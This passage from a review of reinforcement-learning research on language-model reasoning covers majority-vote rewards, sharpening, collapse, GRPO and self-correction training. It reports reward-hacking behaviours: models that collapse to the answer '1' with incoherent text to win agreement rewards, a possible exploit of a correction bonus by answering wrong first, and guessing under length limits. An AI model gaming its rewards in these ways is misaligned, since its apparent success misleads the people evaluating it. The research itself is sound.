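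| 1 | 67% | 27% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 61% |
| 3 | 89% | 9% | 65% |
| In the limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Training raises average accuracy by 23 points, but the model ends up giving the same wrong answer every time on 30% of the questions. Before training, a vote among many samples would already have been right on 70% of all the questions. Training makes a single answer as accurate as that vote was, but doesn't make the vote more accurate.

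Rewarding agreement also makes the model less likely to give other answers. If A is wrong, the chance that at least one of ten samples is right falls from 99% to 61% in three rounds. This matters if a person or a program could have picked the right answer from the ten.

He et al. call this process sharpening, meaning that training moves probability toward the outputs a model already prefers. They distinguish rewards for agreement from rewards for confidence. In their analysis, training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. The best model multiplies the current probability of every solution that reaches the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. A β of about 1.44 doubles the probability of those solutions before rescaling. In practice, one update moves the model only part of the way toward this optimum.

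They conclude that a model trained this way ends up always giving its initial majority answer, as long as the majority never changes and the updates keep working. Their argument treats each question separately, but real models use the same parameters for all questions, which makes training both better and worse than the table suggests.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, on three collections of problems and tested it on other competition problems. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever collection it trained on. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 older AIME problems, training on the votes worked about as well as training on known answers.

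The result was different for DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast with votes as with known answers. In the voting run, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other run's final accuracy, then fell sharply, while the run with known answers kept improving. Just as accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. Training also collapsed when it made more than two passes through MATH, and when the larger Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on DAPO.

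He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the size of the updates and the KL penalty, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000.

They also tried four rewards for confidence, which failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy made answers repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with the majority vote and with a reward called self-certainty, which favors next-token distributions far from uniform.

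Agreement can rise faster than accuracy even without a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 30 AIME 2024 problems they used to test it. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% when rewards were based on votes among the model's answers, and to 62.7% when they were based on the known answers. The 62.7% is an upper bound because that model had trained on the test answers. Agreement rose much faster with votes than with known answers. Accuracy leveled off at around step 125, after agreement had reached its maximum.

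### Lock-in and collapse are different failures

In the table above, the model settles on one answer to each question, and 30% of those answers are wrong. This lock-in limits accuracy to 70% but can't explain why accuracy later falls.

After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. Because all its samples agreed, every solution received the full reward, even though the model was right only when the correct answer happened to be 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loophole, using a hypothetical model that answers 0 to every math problem.

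This collapse also shows that a model's answers can agree even when its confidence is low. The final answers agreed completely, but the text before them was nearly random, so its entropy was very high.

Training can reach this state even though 1 is not the most common answer to most problems at the start, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. A general habit of ending in a particular number can therefore raise agreement on thousands of problems at once. This couldn't happen if each problem had its own parameters. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems this habit is easier to learn than how to solve them. Hard problems may also help start the habit, because when 32 solutions are spread over many answers, a common number such as 1 can win with only a few votes.

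Their explanation fits the results with small sets of problems. When they trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the model's samples came to agree on nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. Once the samples agree on all 30, the reward has no further effect, so training doesn't push the model toward a general habit. With thousands of problems, new disagreements keep coming up, so the reward continues to have an effect.

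He and colleagues tested the effect of training set size by drawing sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and training for 600 steps on each. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. After training on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was about half as large as after training on 512.

The effect also depends on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on math and science. Only the math-specialized Qwen models improved when rewarded for matching the majority vote, although Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while before collapsing after 500 steps, as its answers converged toward a single output.

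He et al. propose using the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with known answers. In seven models, they counted the training steps until less than 1% of the rewards were correct. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from training with known answers, and the test took less than a fifth as much computation as that training.

### Training on wrong answers can correct other questions

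Shared parameters can also help. He et al. trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem each, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 of 25 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

They then trained six copies of the model, again on one problem each, using problems for which the most highly rewarded solution was usually wrong. All six copies came to solve two other problems that the original model had got wrong. But training had corrected the same two problems in the first experiment, so the model was already more confident in their correct solutions. The result shows that sharpening spreads between questions, but not that training on errors can correct the model on a question where it is confidently wrong.

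In a similar experiment using the majority vote, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which a vote among 64 samples was wrong, with more than 40% of the samples giving the same wrong answer. After the first 100 steps, none of the votes in training was right. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved.

Part of this improvement may come from learning the expected answer format rather than from better reasoning. Other researchers, as He and colleagues note, explain the early gains from such rewards this way. A model can learn the format from wrong answers as well as from right ones.

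### Why wrong votes may cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training update adds up the gradients from all the questions in the batch, where a gradient is a change to the model's parameters with a size and a direction. When the majority answer is right, rewarding answers that match the majority produces the same gradient as rewarding answers that match the known answer. The two kinds of training therefore differ only on questions where the majority is wrong.

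Suppose every question contributes 1 unit in a shared, useful direction, and 30% of the votes are wrong, each adding an error of 5 units. With 1,000 questions, the useful part adds up to 1,000 units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to only about 5 × √300, or 87 units. In a batch of ten questions, the errors would be almost as large as the useful part. If all the errors pointed in the same direction, 1,000 questions would produce 1,500 units of error, and a larger batch wouldn't help.

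Wilson and colleagues tested which case is closer to reality by computing both updates from the same solutions for five models. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for the random choice of questions, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, for all five models.

They also corrupted rewards based on known answers. Reversing a random 20% of the rewards left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule, starting with the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. Reversing 30% by this rule turned the update slightly away from the right direction. The effect of reward errors therefore depends more on what they have in common than on how many there are.

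On this account, a wrong majority vote has little effect even on the question where it occurs. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from the whole batch still increased the expected share of correct answers on 82% of them.

The effect also appeared on questions outside the training data. Among the hardest problems of the MATH-500 test, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training with votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change. The 70% limit in the earlier table is therefore not strict, because training on other questions can correct a wrong majority answer.

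This is good evidence that rewards for agreement can track rewards based on known answers early in training. However, the comparison of directions leaves out questions on which all samples were right or all were wrong, which made up 92 of the 256 in the batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. When all samples are wrong but disagree, a reward based on the known answer has no effect, but the vote still reinforces a wrong answer.

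Second, the training runs stopped after about 20 steps, long before the collapses that other researchers saw. Even by then, rewards based on known answers had worked better than rewards based on votes. On all of MATH-500, training with known answers raised single-answer accuracy by 26 points and the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples by 10. Training with votes raised single-answer accuracy by 24 points but majority-vote accuracy by only 3, so most of the improvement from votes was sharpening.

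Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many questions share an error, such as a common misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors add up. They also found that errors from successive steps pointed partly in the same direction and accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

### When a question locks in

The vote in each step includes only a few samples, so the model's most likely answer doesn't always win. In the example with A at 50% and B at 40%, B wins 38% of votes among 8 samples and about 27% among 32. If B wins several early votes, it can become the most likely answer and stay that way.

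Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this race on ten-option multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with a single letter. They counted a question as locked in once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued to 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and on none of them did another letter later become more probable than the locked-in one.

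The outcome usually depends on a short period at the start. While two answers are close, chance in a few votes can decide which one leads. Once one answer is clearly ahead, it wins most votes and its lead grows. For the simplest case, in which every answer has its own parameter, Hwang and colleagues prove a formula for small updates. The runner-up's chance of winning is the probability that a normally distributed random number exceeds the initial gap between the top two answers, scaled by the size of the updates and the noise of the votes. With smaller updates, more votes contribute before the outcome is settled, so chance is less likely to overcome a given gap.

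In a real network, an update to one letter also changes the probabilities of the others. If the runner-up is less affected than the leader when the unpopular letters lose probability, it can overtake the leader. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate how the letters' probabilities would change. The simulations predicted the winning letter better than a statistical model that used only the initial probabilities, even though that model was fitted to the actual outcomes.

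The answer that initially led the vote lost more often when training covered many questions together. It won on 68% of questions in sets of 64, compared with 83% when training covered each question alone. An upset can correct a mistake, since for one model the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of 500 questions. But the noise in the votes doesn't favor the right answer, so it can also overturn a correct majority.

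### What exploration can and cannot do

One response to lock-in is to add an exploration term to the reward or training objective to keep probability spread over many answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that exploration cannot overturn a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike.

The proof applies to a model that trains on a single question and follows the average update, without sampling noise. Because training treats all answers alike, swapping the names of two answers only swaps their updates. Two answers with equal probability therefore get equal updates and stay tied. The same holds backward in time, so two answers that are tied now must always have been tied. If A starts ahead, B can't overtake it, because the two would first have to become equal. Exploration can therefore determine whether the model commits to A and how firmly, but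 it can't make B more likely than A. In practice, both sampling noise and parameters shared with other questions can break this rule.

Exploration can still keep B among the samples. Hwang and Hwang tested this with a bonus for rare answers. If N of G samples give an answer, its bonus is c × ln(G/N), where c sets the strength. When a question has nearly locked in, seven of eight samples might give the leading answer and one might give another. With c = 0.6, the reward is 1 + 0.6 × ln(8/7), or 1.08, for the leading answer and 0.6 × ln 8, or 1.25, for the rare one, so the rare answer becomes more probable. The two rewards are equal at c = 1/ln 7, or 0.51, and below that strength the leading answer keeps becoming more probable.

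They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's majority answer before training was wrong on half of them. The table shows the results after 200 steps with c = 0.6.

| | Before training | Votes only | Votes and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers is right | Not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| The answer that a separate reward model picks from 32 is right | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

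Without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that weren't already close to lock-in had locked in by the end, compared with at most 2% with it. Training with votes alone brought the accuracy of single answers close to 50%, the share of problems with a correct initial majority, as the simple arithmetic predicts. Adding the bonus preserved far more correct answers but eliminated almost all the gain in single-answer accuracy. When a separate model chose among the answers, the untrained model provided the best set to choose from.

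The bonus's effect also depends on when it is added. Many training programs divide the rewards for each question by how much they vary among the samples. Close to lock-in, the rewards vary little, so the division magnifies the reward for agreement. When Hwang and Hwang added the same bonus after the division, it was too weak relative to this magnified reward, and 62% to 77% of the problems still locked in.

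### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies keep the model from giving the same answer to every question, but fewer address cases where the majority answer is wrong. The experiments used different models and data, so the table can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Tested by | Result | Outside information it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training at the peak | Shafayat and colleagues | Close to peak accuracy on all test sets | A few problems with known answers |
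| Use votes from a frozen copy of the original model | Shafayat and colleagues | Stable training, similar accuracy to changing votes | None |
| Train on the easiest third of the problems | Shafayat and colleagues | No collapse in three passes through the data | None, if agreement decides which problems are easy |
| Train on at most 128 problems | He and colleagues | No collapse in 600 steps | None |
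| Weight votes by confidence and weaken updates where answers vary little | Yang and colleagues | Average accuracy up from 51.6% to 53.3% | None |
| Add a bonus for rare answers | Hwang and Hwang | Almost no lock-in, but less accurate single answers than without the bonus | None |
| Fine-tune on written-out reasoning first | Rahman and colleagues | Votes now improved a Llama model | 43,500 problems with checked solutions |

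The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. To detect the peak, Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small sample of one kind of problem was enough. Stopping then keeps the gains from sharpening, but the model has already become more confident in its wrong majority answers.

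Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the model prevents the collapse because the target answers no longer change. A model that answers 1 to everything then gets a reward only where the original model's majority answer was 1. But the wrong majority answers stay fixed too, and the model trains toward them in every pass through the data.

The evidence on frozen votes conflicts. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on them led to about the same accuracy as training on votes from the current model. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes were almost as accurate as current ones but produced much less of the update that known answers would have produced. Frozen votes may slow progress toward a similar result, which would fit both findings because Wilson and colleagues looked at individual updates, whereas Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over a long run.

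Training on the easiest third of DAPO did about as well as training on the whole collection with known answers. It made little difference whether the researchers picked the easy problems by the original model's accuracy or by the agreement between its answers, which can be measured without known answers. Average reward on these problems soon reached about 0.9, so the model had little left to gain from a shortcut. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still lead to a collapse. Training only on easy problems also leaves out the hardest questions, for which known answers are most likely to be missing.

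Zhang and colleagues measure agreement between a solution's intermediate steps and its final answer. After each step, they compute how probable the model finds each of the final answers in its samples. A solution scores well if its own final answer is the most probable one after most steps and the model settles on it early. In their data, correct solutions showed this pattern more than incorrect ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 51.2% of MATH-500 when trained with this reward, compared with 51.8% when trained with a standard method that uses known answers.

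This comes close to rewarding prefix consistency. A solution to the crate problem that writes 74 early and continues directly to 65 could score higher than one that starts toward 65 and then corrects itself. The measure also can't detect a complete collapse, because when all samples end in 0, there is no other answer for a step to favor. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable steps to keep the samples diverse.

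Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning changes the starting model rather than the reward. Rahman and colleagues noticed that Llama models often reached correct answers through steps that didn't support them. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,500 math problems, using either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Training with votes then improved the model fine-tuned on full reasoning, but not the one fine-tuned on solutions alone. The improvement was larger when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The reasoning came from outside the model, and the researchers kept only examples with correct final answers, so this remedy supplies outside information before the voting starts.

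## Reinforcement learning that rewards checked answers

A verifiable reward comes from a check outside the model, such as a known answer to a math problem or a set of tests for code. If most of a model's solutions to the crate problem end in 65, a majority vote rewards those, but a check against the known answer still rewards the ones that end in 75, which is correct. The check usually covers the end result but not the steps leading to it.

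Rewarding text that a model wrote itself began as a remedy for exposure bias. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) rewarded small models for how much their text overlapped with a reference text. Starting from an untrained model didn't work because, with about 10,000 words to choose from at every position, it almost never wrote anything worth rewarding. They therefore began with teacher forcing, then had the model write the last two or three words of each text itself, and gradually extended this to the whole text.

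On German-to-English translation, the overlap score was 17.7 with teacher forcing, 20.1 with scheduled sampling and 20.7 with the new method. Part of such gains may come from training on the same score the researchers tested on. When they trained a headline-writing model on one overlap score, it got 5.8 on another, compared with 8.2 for teacher forcing.

### How the reward acts on four solutions

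Many recent experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and the program gives each solution a number called its advantage. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

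Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage. Training makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the model writes four solutions to the crate problem, and their rewards have an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Solution | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 14 = 84. 84 − 9 = 75. | Right throughout | 1 | +0.58 |
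| 6 × 14 = 74. Wait, 6 × 14 = 84. 84 − 9 = 75. | The model repairs a wrong step | 1 | +0.58 |
| 6 × 14 = 74. 74 − 9 = 65. | A wrong step leads to a wrong answer | 0 | −1.73 |
| 6 × 14 = 74. 74 − 9 = 75. | Two wrong steps cancel out | 1 | +0.58 |

Adding up the advantages of the solutions that share a token shows roughly how training changes its probability.

| Text so far ends in | Next token | Sum of advantages |
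|---|---|---|
| 6 × 14 = (first time) | 84 | +0.58 |
| 6 × 14 = (first time) | 74 | −0.58 |
| 6 × 14 = 74. | Wait | +0.58 |
| 6 × 14 = 74. | 74, starting the subtraction | −1.15 |
| 74 − 9 = | 65 | −1.73 |
| 74 − 9 = | 75 | +0.58 |

Training makes the model more likely to follow the mistake with "Wait" and a correction. Clean reference text can't teach this directly, because it never contains the 74. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary reasoning data, which usually omits the failed attempts behind the polished solution. But the program can reward a repair only if the model writes one. If the model follows the mistake with "Wait" once in a thousand times, only 1.6% of groups of 16 solutions would contain a repair, even if all 16 contained the mistake.

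The reward also reinforces errors. It makes the false equation 74 − 9 = 75 more probable and the correct result, 65, less probable. The model would thus learn to disregard its own intermediate result, as it can under scheduled sampling. The two rewarded solutions that contain the wrong product, 74, also raise its probability, which falls overall only because the failed solution lowers it by more.

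*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) derives the general rule that GRPO makes a feature more probable if it occurs in a larger share of a group's successful solutions than of its failed ones. The 74 occurs in two-thirds of the successes and all the failures, so training discourages it. If the model learned to repair the mistake so reliably that solutions with a 74 succeeded as often as the rest, the reward would no longer discourage it.

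A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the failed solutions and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. In the example, two of the three remaining solutions contain the 74, and no failure counts against it. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared the two methods on a small transformer that shortened strings of letters by fixed rules. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, but the researchers could check every step. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid steps, while reinforcement learning kept them rare.

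### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding right answers favors sound reasoning on average. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group of solutions, the average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 60%, α = 95% and β = 15%, these are +0.66 and −0.99.

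The effect depends on the gap between α and β. If a model can find the answer without its written reasoning, β is close to α and the reward has little effect on the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on a collection of puzzles, training could raise accuracy without making the answer depend more on the written reasoning or making the reasoning sufficient for a verifier to work out the answer. The paper attributes this to the models' ability to solve many of the puzzles without written reasoning.

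Some models can also memorize answers. Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight math problems with known answers. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached a plateau in training reward after 55 steps. By then, its accuracy on the MATH-500 test had risen by 11 points. A math-specialized Qwen model half that size took 302 steps to reach its plateau and gained 30 points. Rahman and colleagues link the difference to the unsupported reasoning they had noticed in Llama models.

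Length limits create another incentive to guess, because an unfinished solution gets no reward and a guess is sometimes right. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained trillion-parameter model. The model sometimes broke off long solutions and guessed. In one example, it stopped counting the triangles in a grid and gave 20 as an "educated guess".

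To reduce these problems, researchers have proposed giving credit for individual steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) penalizes a failed solution only from its first wrong step onward, so the correct steps before it don't become less likely. This requires finding the first wrong step, which *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a model to do using only final outcomes. It assumes that a solution is right only if every step is right.

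A repaired solution breaks that principle because it contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer. The paper therefore distinguishes a solution's history from its current state, since a later step can correct an earlier error. Without this distinction, a step-level reward could penalize solutions that show the model how to recover from errors. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) scores reasoning more broadly, using a list of criteria that changes during training.

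### Training a model to correct its own answers

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to correct itself by training on its own text. The math experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now long out of date. The model answered each problem, was told there might be an error, and answered again. The prompt was the same whether or not the first answer was right.

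The table shows results on MATH-500. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answer fixed | Right answer spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitate the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitate pairs of a wrong and a right answer | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
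| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a bonus for corrections | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Supervised training on the model's own corrections failed for two reasons. First, the mistakes in the training data came from an earlier version of the model. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of those mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. DAgger addresses the same mismatch by collecting new situations in every round. Second, the trained models tended to repeat their first answer with few or no changes, and the model in the fourth row stopped correcting altogether.

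Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts solved only the first of these problems. The model trained on its current mistakes, but accuracy rose equally on both attempts. The model soon learned to leave its first answer unchanged. On the training problems, getting the answer right on the first attempt and repeating it earns as much reward as correcting a mistake.

Kumar and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer and uses a KL penalty to keep first answers close to the original model's, which makes it harder for the model to succeed just by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α times the change in reward from the first to the second. With α = 2, the second answer gets 3 if it fixes a mistake, 1 if it repeats a right answer, 0 if it is wrong again and −2 if it replaces a right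 answer with a wrong one.

A model could exploit this bonus by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it, since the total reward would be 3, compared with 2 for two right answers. This does not appear to have happened on MATH-500, where first answers became more accurate. The second attempt improved accuracy by 4.4 points with the full method, but only by 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. After reinforcement learning on single answers, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

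Most of the benefit in math came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened was 14.4 points lower than before the training, while the share where the model corrected a wrong answer was only 1.2 points higher. Corrections increased more in programming, where the researchers trained a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of problems that this model fixed on the second attempt rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. Training it to imitate pairs of wrong and right answers instead lowered the share from 7.9% to 4.3%.

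Later reasoning models often check and revise their work within a single answer. Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-parameter model learned to do this from rewards for the final answer and its format, whereas a model with 104 billion parameters needed an extra reward for doing so. They give examples but don't count how often the checks caught real mistakes.

### Learning to recover from a wrong start

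Several methods from 2026 put wrong steps into training on purpose. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses problems that a model already solves almost every time. Such problems normally teach the model little, because nearly every advantage is zero. The method gives the model the beginning of a failed solution to continue from. One version chooses the length of that beginning so that about half of the continuations succeed.

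To test recovery, the researchers took 131 questions from MATH-500 that every model in the comparison sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They cut off one of each model's wrong solutions to each question at every 10% of its length, from 10% to 90%, and sampled 32 continuations from each point. They report that training on failed beginnings improves recovery. The test is close to real use because each model continued its own mistakes, but the mistakes differed between models and some may have been easier to repair.

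*Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses supervised training but avoids teaching the mistake. The wrong beginning stays in the prefix, and the loss counts only the tokens of the successful continuation. In the crate problem, the model would train on "Wait, 6 × 14 = 84" but not on the 74 that came before it. An answer-only reward, by contrast, applies equally to every token of a repaired solution, including the mistake.

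*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to correct itself after a wrong step by making the correction more probable relative to the wrong step that would otherwise come next. In the crate problem, the training would make the correction to 84 more probable relative to "74 − 9 = 65". This identifies exactly where the model should stop being consistent with its prefix, which a reward for the final answer does not.

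A model can also learn to abandon a bad start. *Search, Fail, Recover* trains models to backtrack to an earlier point from which they can still reach a solution. *Re²* (2026) found that models were often less accurate when they continued from a wrong beginning than when they started over. It uses reinforcement learning to teach them when to restart.

It is less clear whether ordinary training on checked answers makes models better at detecting mistakes. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, saved at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions to grade-school problems and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. For one type of error, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect),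 with no clear trend over training. Two other types showed the same pattern.

Bangera and Gupta conclude that the training didn't change how the model represents errors. But a model can represent a mistake without acting on it, so training could make the model better at correcting mistakes without changing these scores. Also, the first version they examined had already been through 200 training steps.

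### Whether training adds ability or only sharpens

A verifiable reward can raise accuracy by sharpening a model's output distribution toward correct answers, whereas a majority vote sharpens it toward the most common ones. Researchers disagree about whether a verifiable reward can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by their success within k attempts, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right. For example, if training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 80% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0%, its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 40%. However, its average chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts falls from 96%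 to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On a math benchmark called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models also already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could solve problems they couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied made existing solutions easier to sample but didn't add new reasoning.

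Wen and colleagues object that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore had another language model check the reasoning and counted only right answers with sound reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

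Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On a grade-school benchmark, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six, too few problems to settle the matter. Guessing correctly is also much harder in programming, where an answer must pass all the tests. The opposing evidence from Wen and colleagues relies on an 8-billion-parameter judge, although they checked its reliability by hand.

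Controlled tasks provide clearer evidence of new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that staged reinforcement learning brought a model to 100% on a family of artificial programming problems designed to require new strategies. In the letter-string task of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the hardest problems one rule at a time. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

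The model had learned to combine steps. If the rules shorten "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", a model can replace "bae" with "a" in a single step. These shortcuts were absent from the pretraining data, but the model began using them more often after about 5,000 rounds of training, and they outnumbered ordinary steps after about 12,500. The model trained only on the first three of five difficulty levels, so it could discover shortcuts on problems it sometimes solved and then use them on problems it had always failed. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

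Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues the opposite with a theorem. Suppose a model chooses at random between two strategies, one that solves 70% of problems and another that solves the remaining 30%, and training raises the first strategy's share from 50% to 80%. Success on a single attempt rises from 50% to 62% overall but falls from 50% to 20% on the second strategy's problems. With two attempts per problem, the model still solves more problems than before training (78% versus 75%), but with three it solves fewer (84% versus 88%).

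Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, any gain in single-attempt success lowers success on some problem. If this loss reaches the hardest problems, the original model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. Neither result holds if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The proof also assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, so it doesn't cover a model that learns a new strategy or gets better at an old one. It explains how sharpening can narrow the range of problems a model solves, but it doesn't rule out other effects of training.

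Two studies from 2026 followed models during training. Tang and colleagues found that the trillion-parameter model's success within 1,024 attempts rose early and then leveled off, while its success on a single attempt kept rising. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening, and regard the knowledge from pretraining as the upper limit. Bangera and Gupta's small model improved from 58.0% to 61.3% on a single attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 attempts. The second gain is three more problems out of 128, which is better evidence that the model didn't lose much ability than that it gained a new one.

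As of late 2026, the claim that this training can only sharpen existing abilities is no longer tenable, but sharpening still seems to account for much of its effect. New abilities are most likely when a model can already perform the parts of a solution and is rewarded for combining them on easier problems. When a model never succeeds by itself, outside help can give it a starting point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, then reinforcement learning. This raised the success rates of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, both on a single attempt and within 256 attempts.

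The loss of rare solutions may also be partly avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it to training that commits to a wrong answer after too few samples. The paper recommends sharpening on easy problems while preserving variety on problems the model solves only occasionally.

### Confidence on the model's own text

Post-training also changes how models predict their own text. G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model was more confident on its own answers than on any other model's. The entropy gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token for those with about 70 billion.

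The researchers tested OLMo-3 32B after each stage of training to find out when the gap arises. It was almost absent after pretraining and appeared with supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Preference training with DPO extended the gap to other formats, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards widened it further.

Lower entropy means that a model is more confident, not that it is more accurate, and a model may be more confident on its own text even when it is building on a mistake. The confidence gap also appeared during supervised fine-tuning on text the model didn't write, so the result doesn't show that training on self-written text causes it. G. and Lindsey suggest that unsurprising text makes a model more confident about what comes next, and a model's own text is usually unsurprising to it. When they artificially strengthened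 the model's internal signal for surprise, entropy rose.

When the researchers started an answer with text on a topic the model hadn't been about to choose, the model's entropy rose, and it could sometimes report that someone else had written the beginning. A model may therefore react differently to a planted 74 than to one it wrote itself. Tests of recovery are more informative when the model being tested wrote the wrong beginning, as in the experiment with failed solutions to MATH-500.
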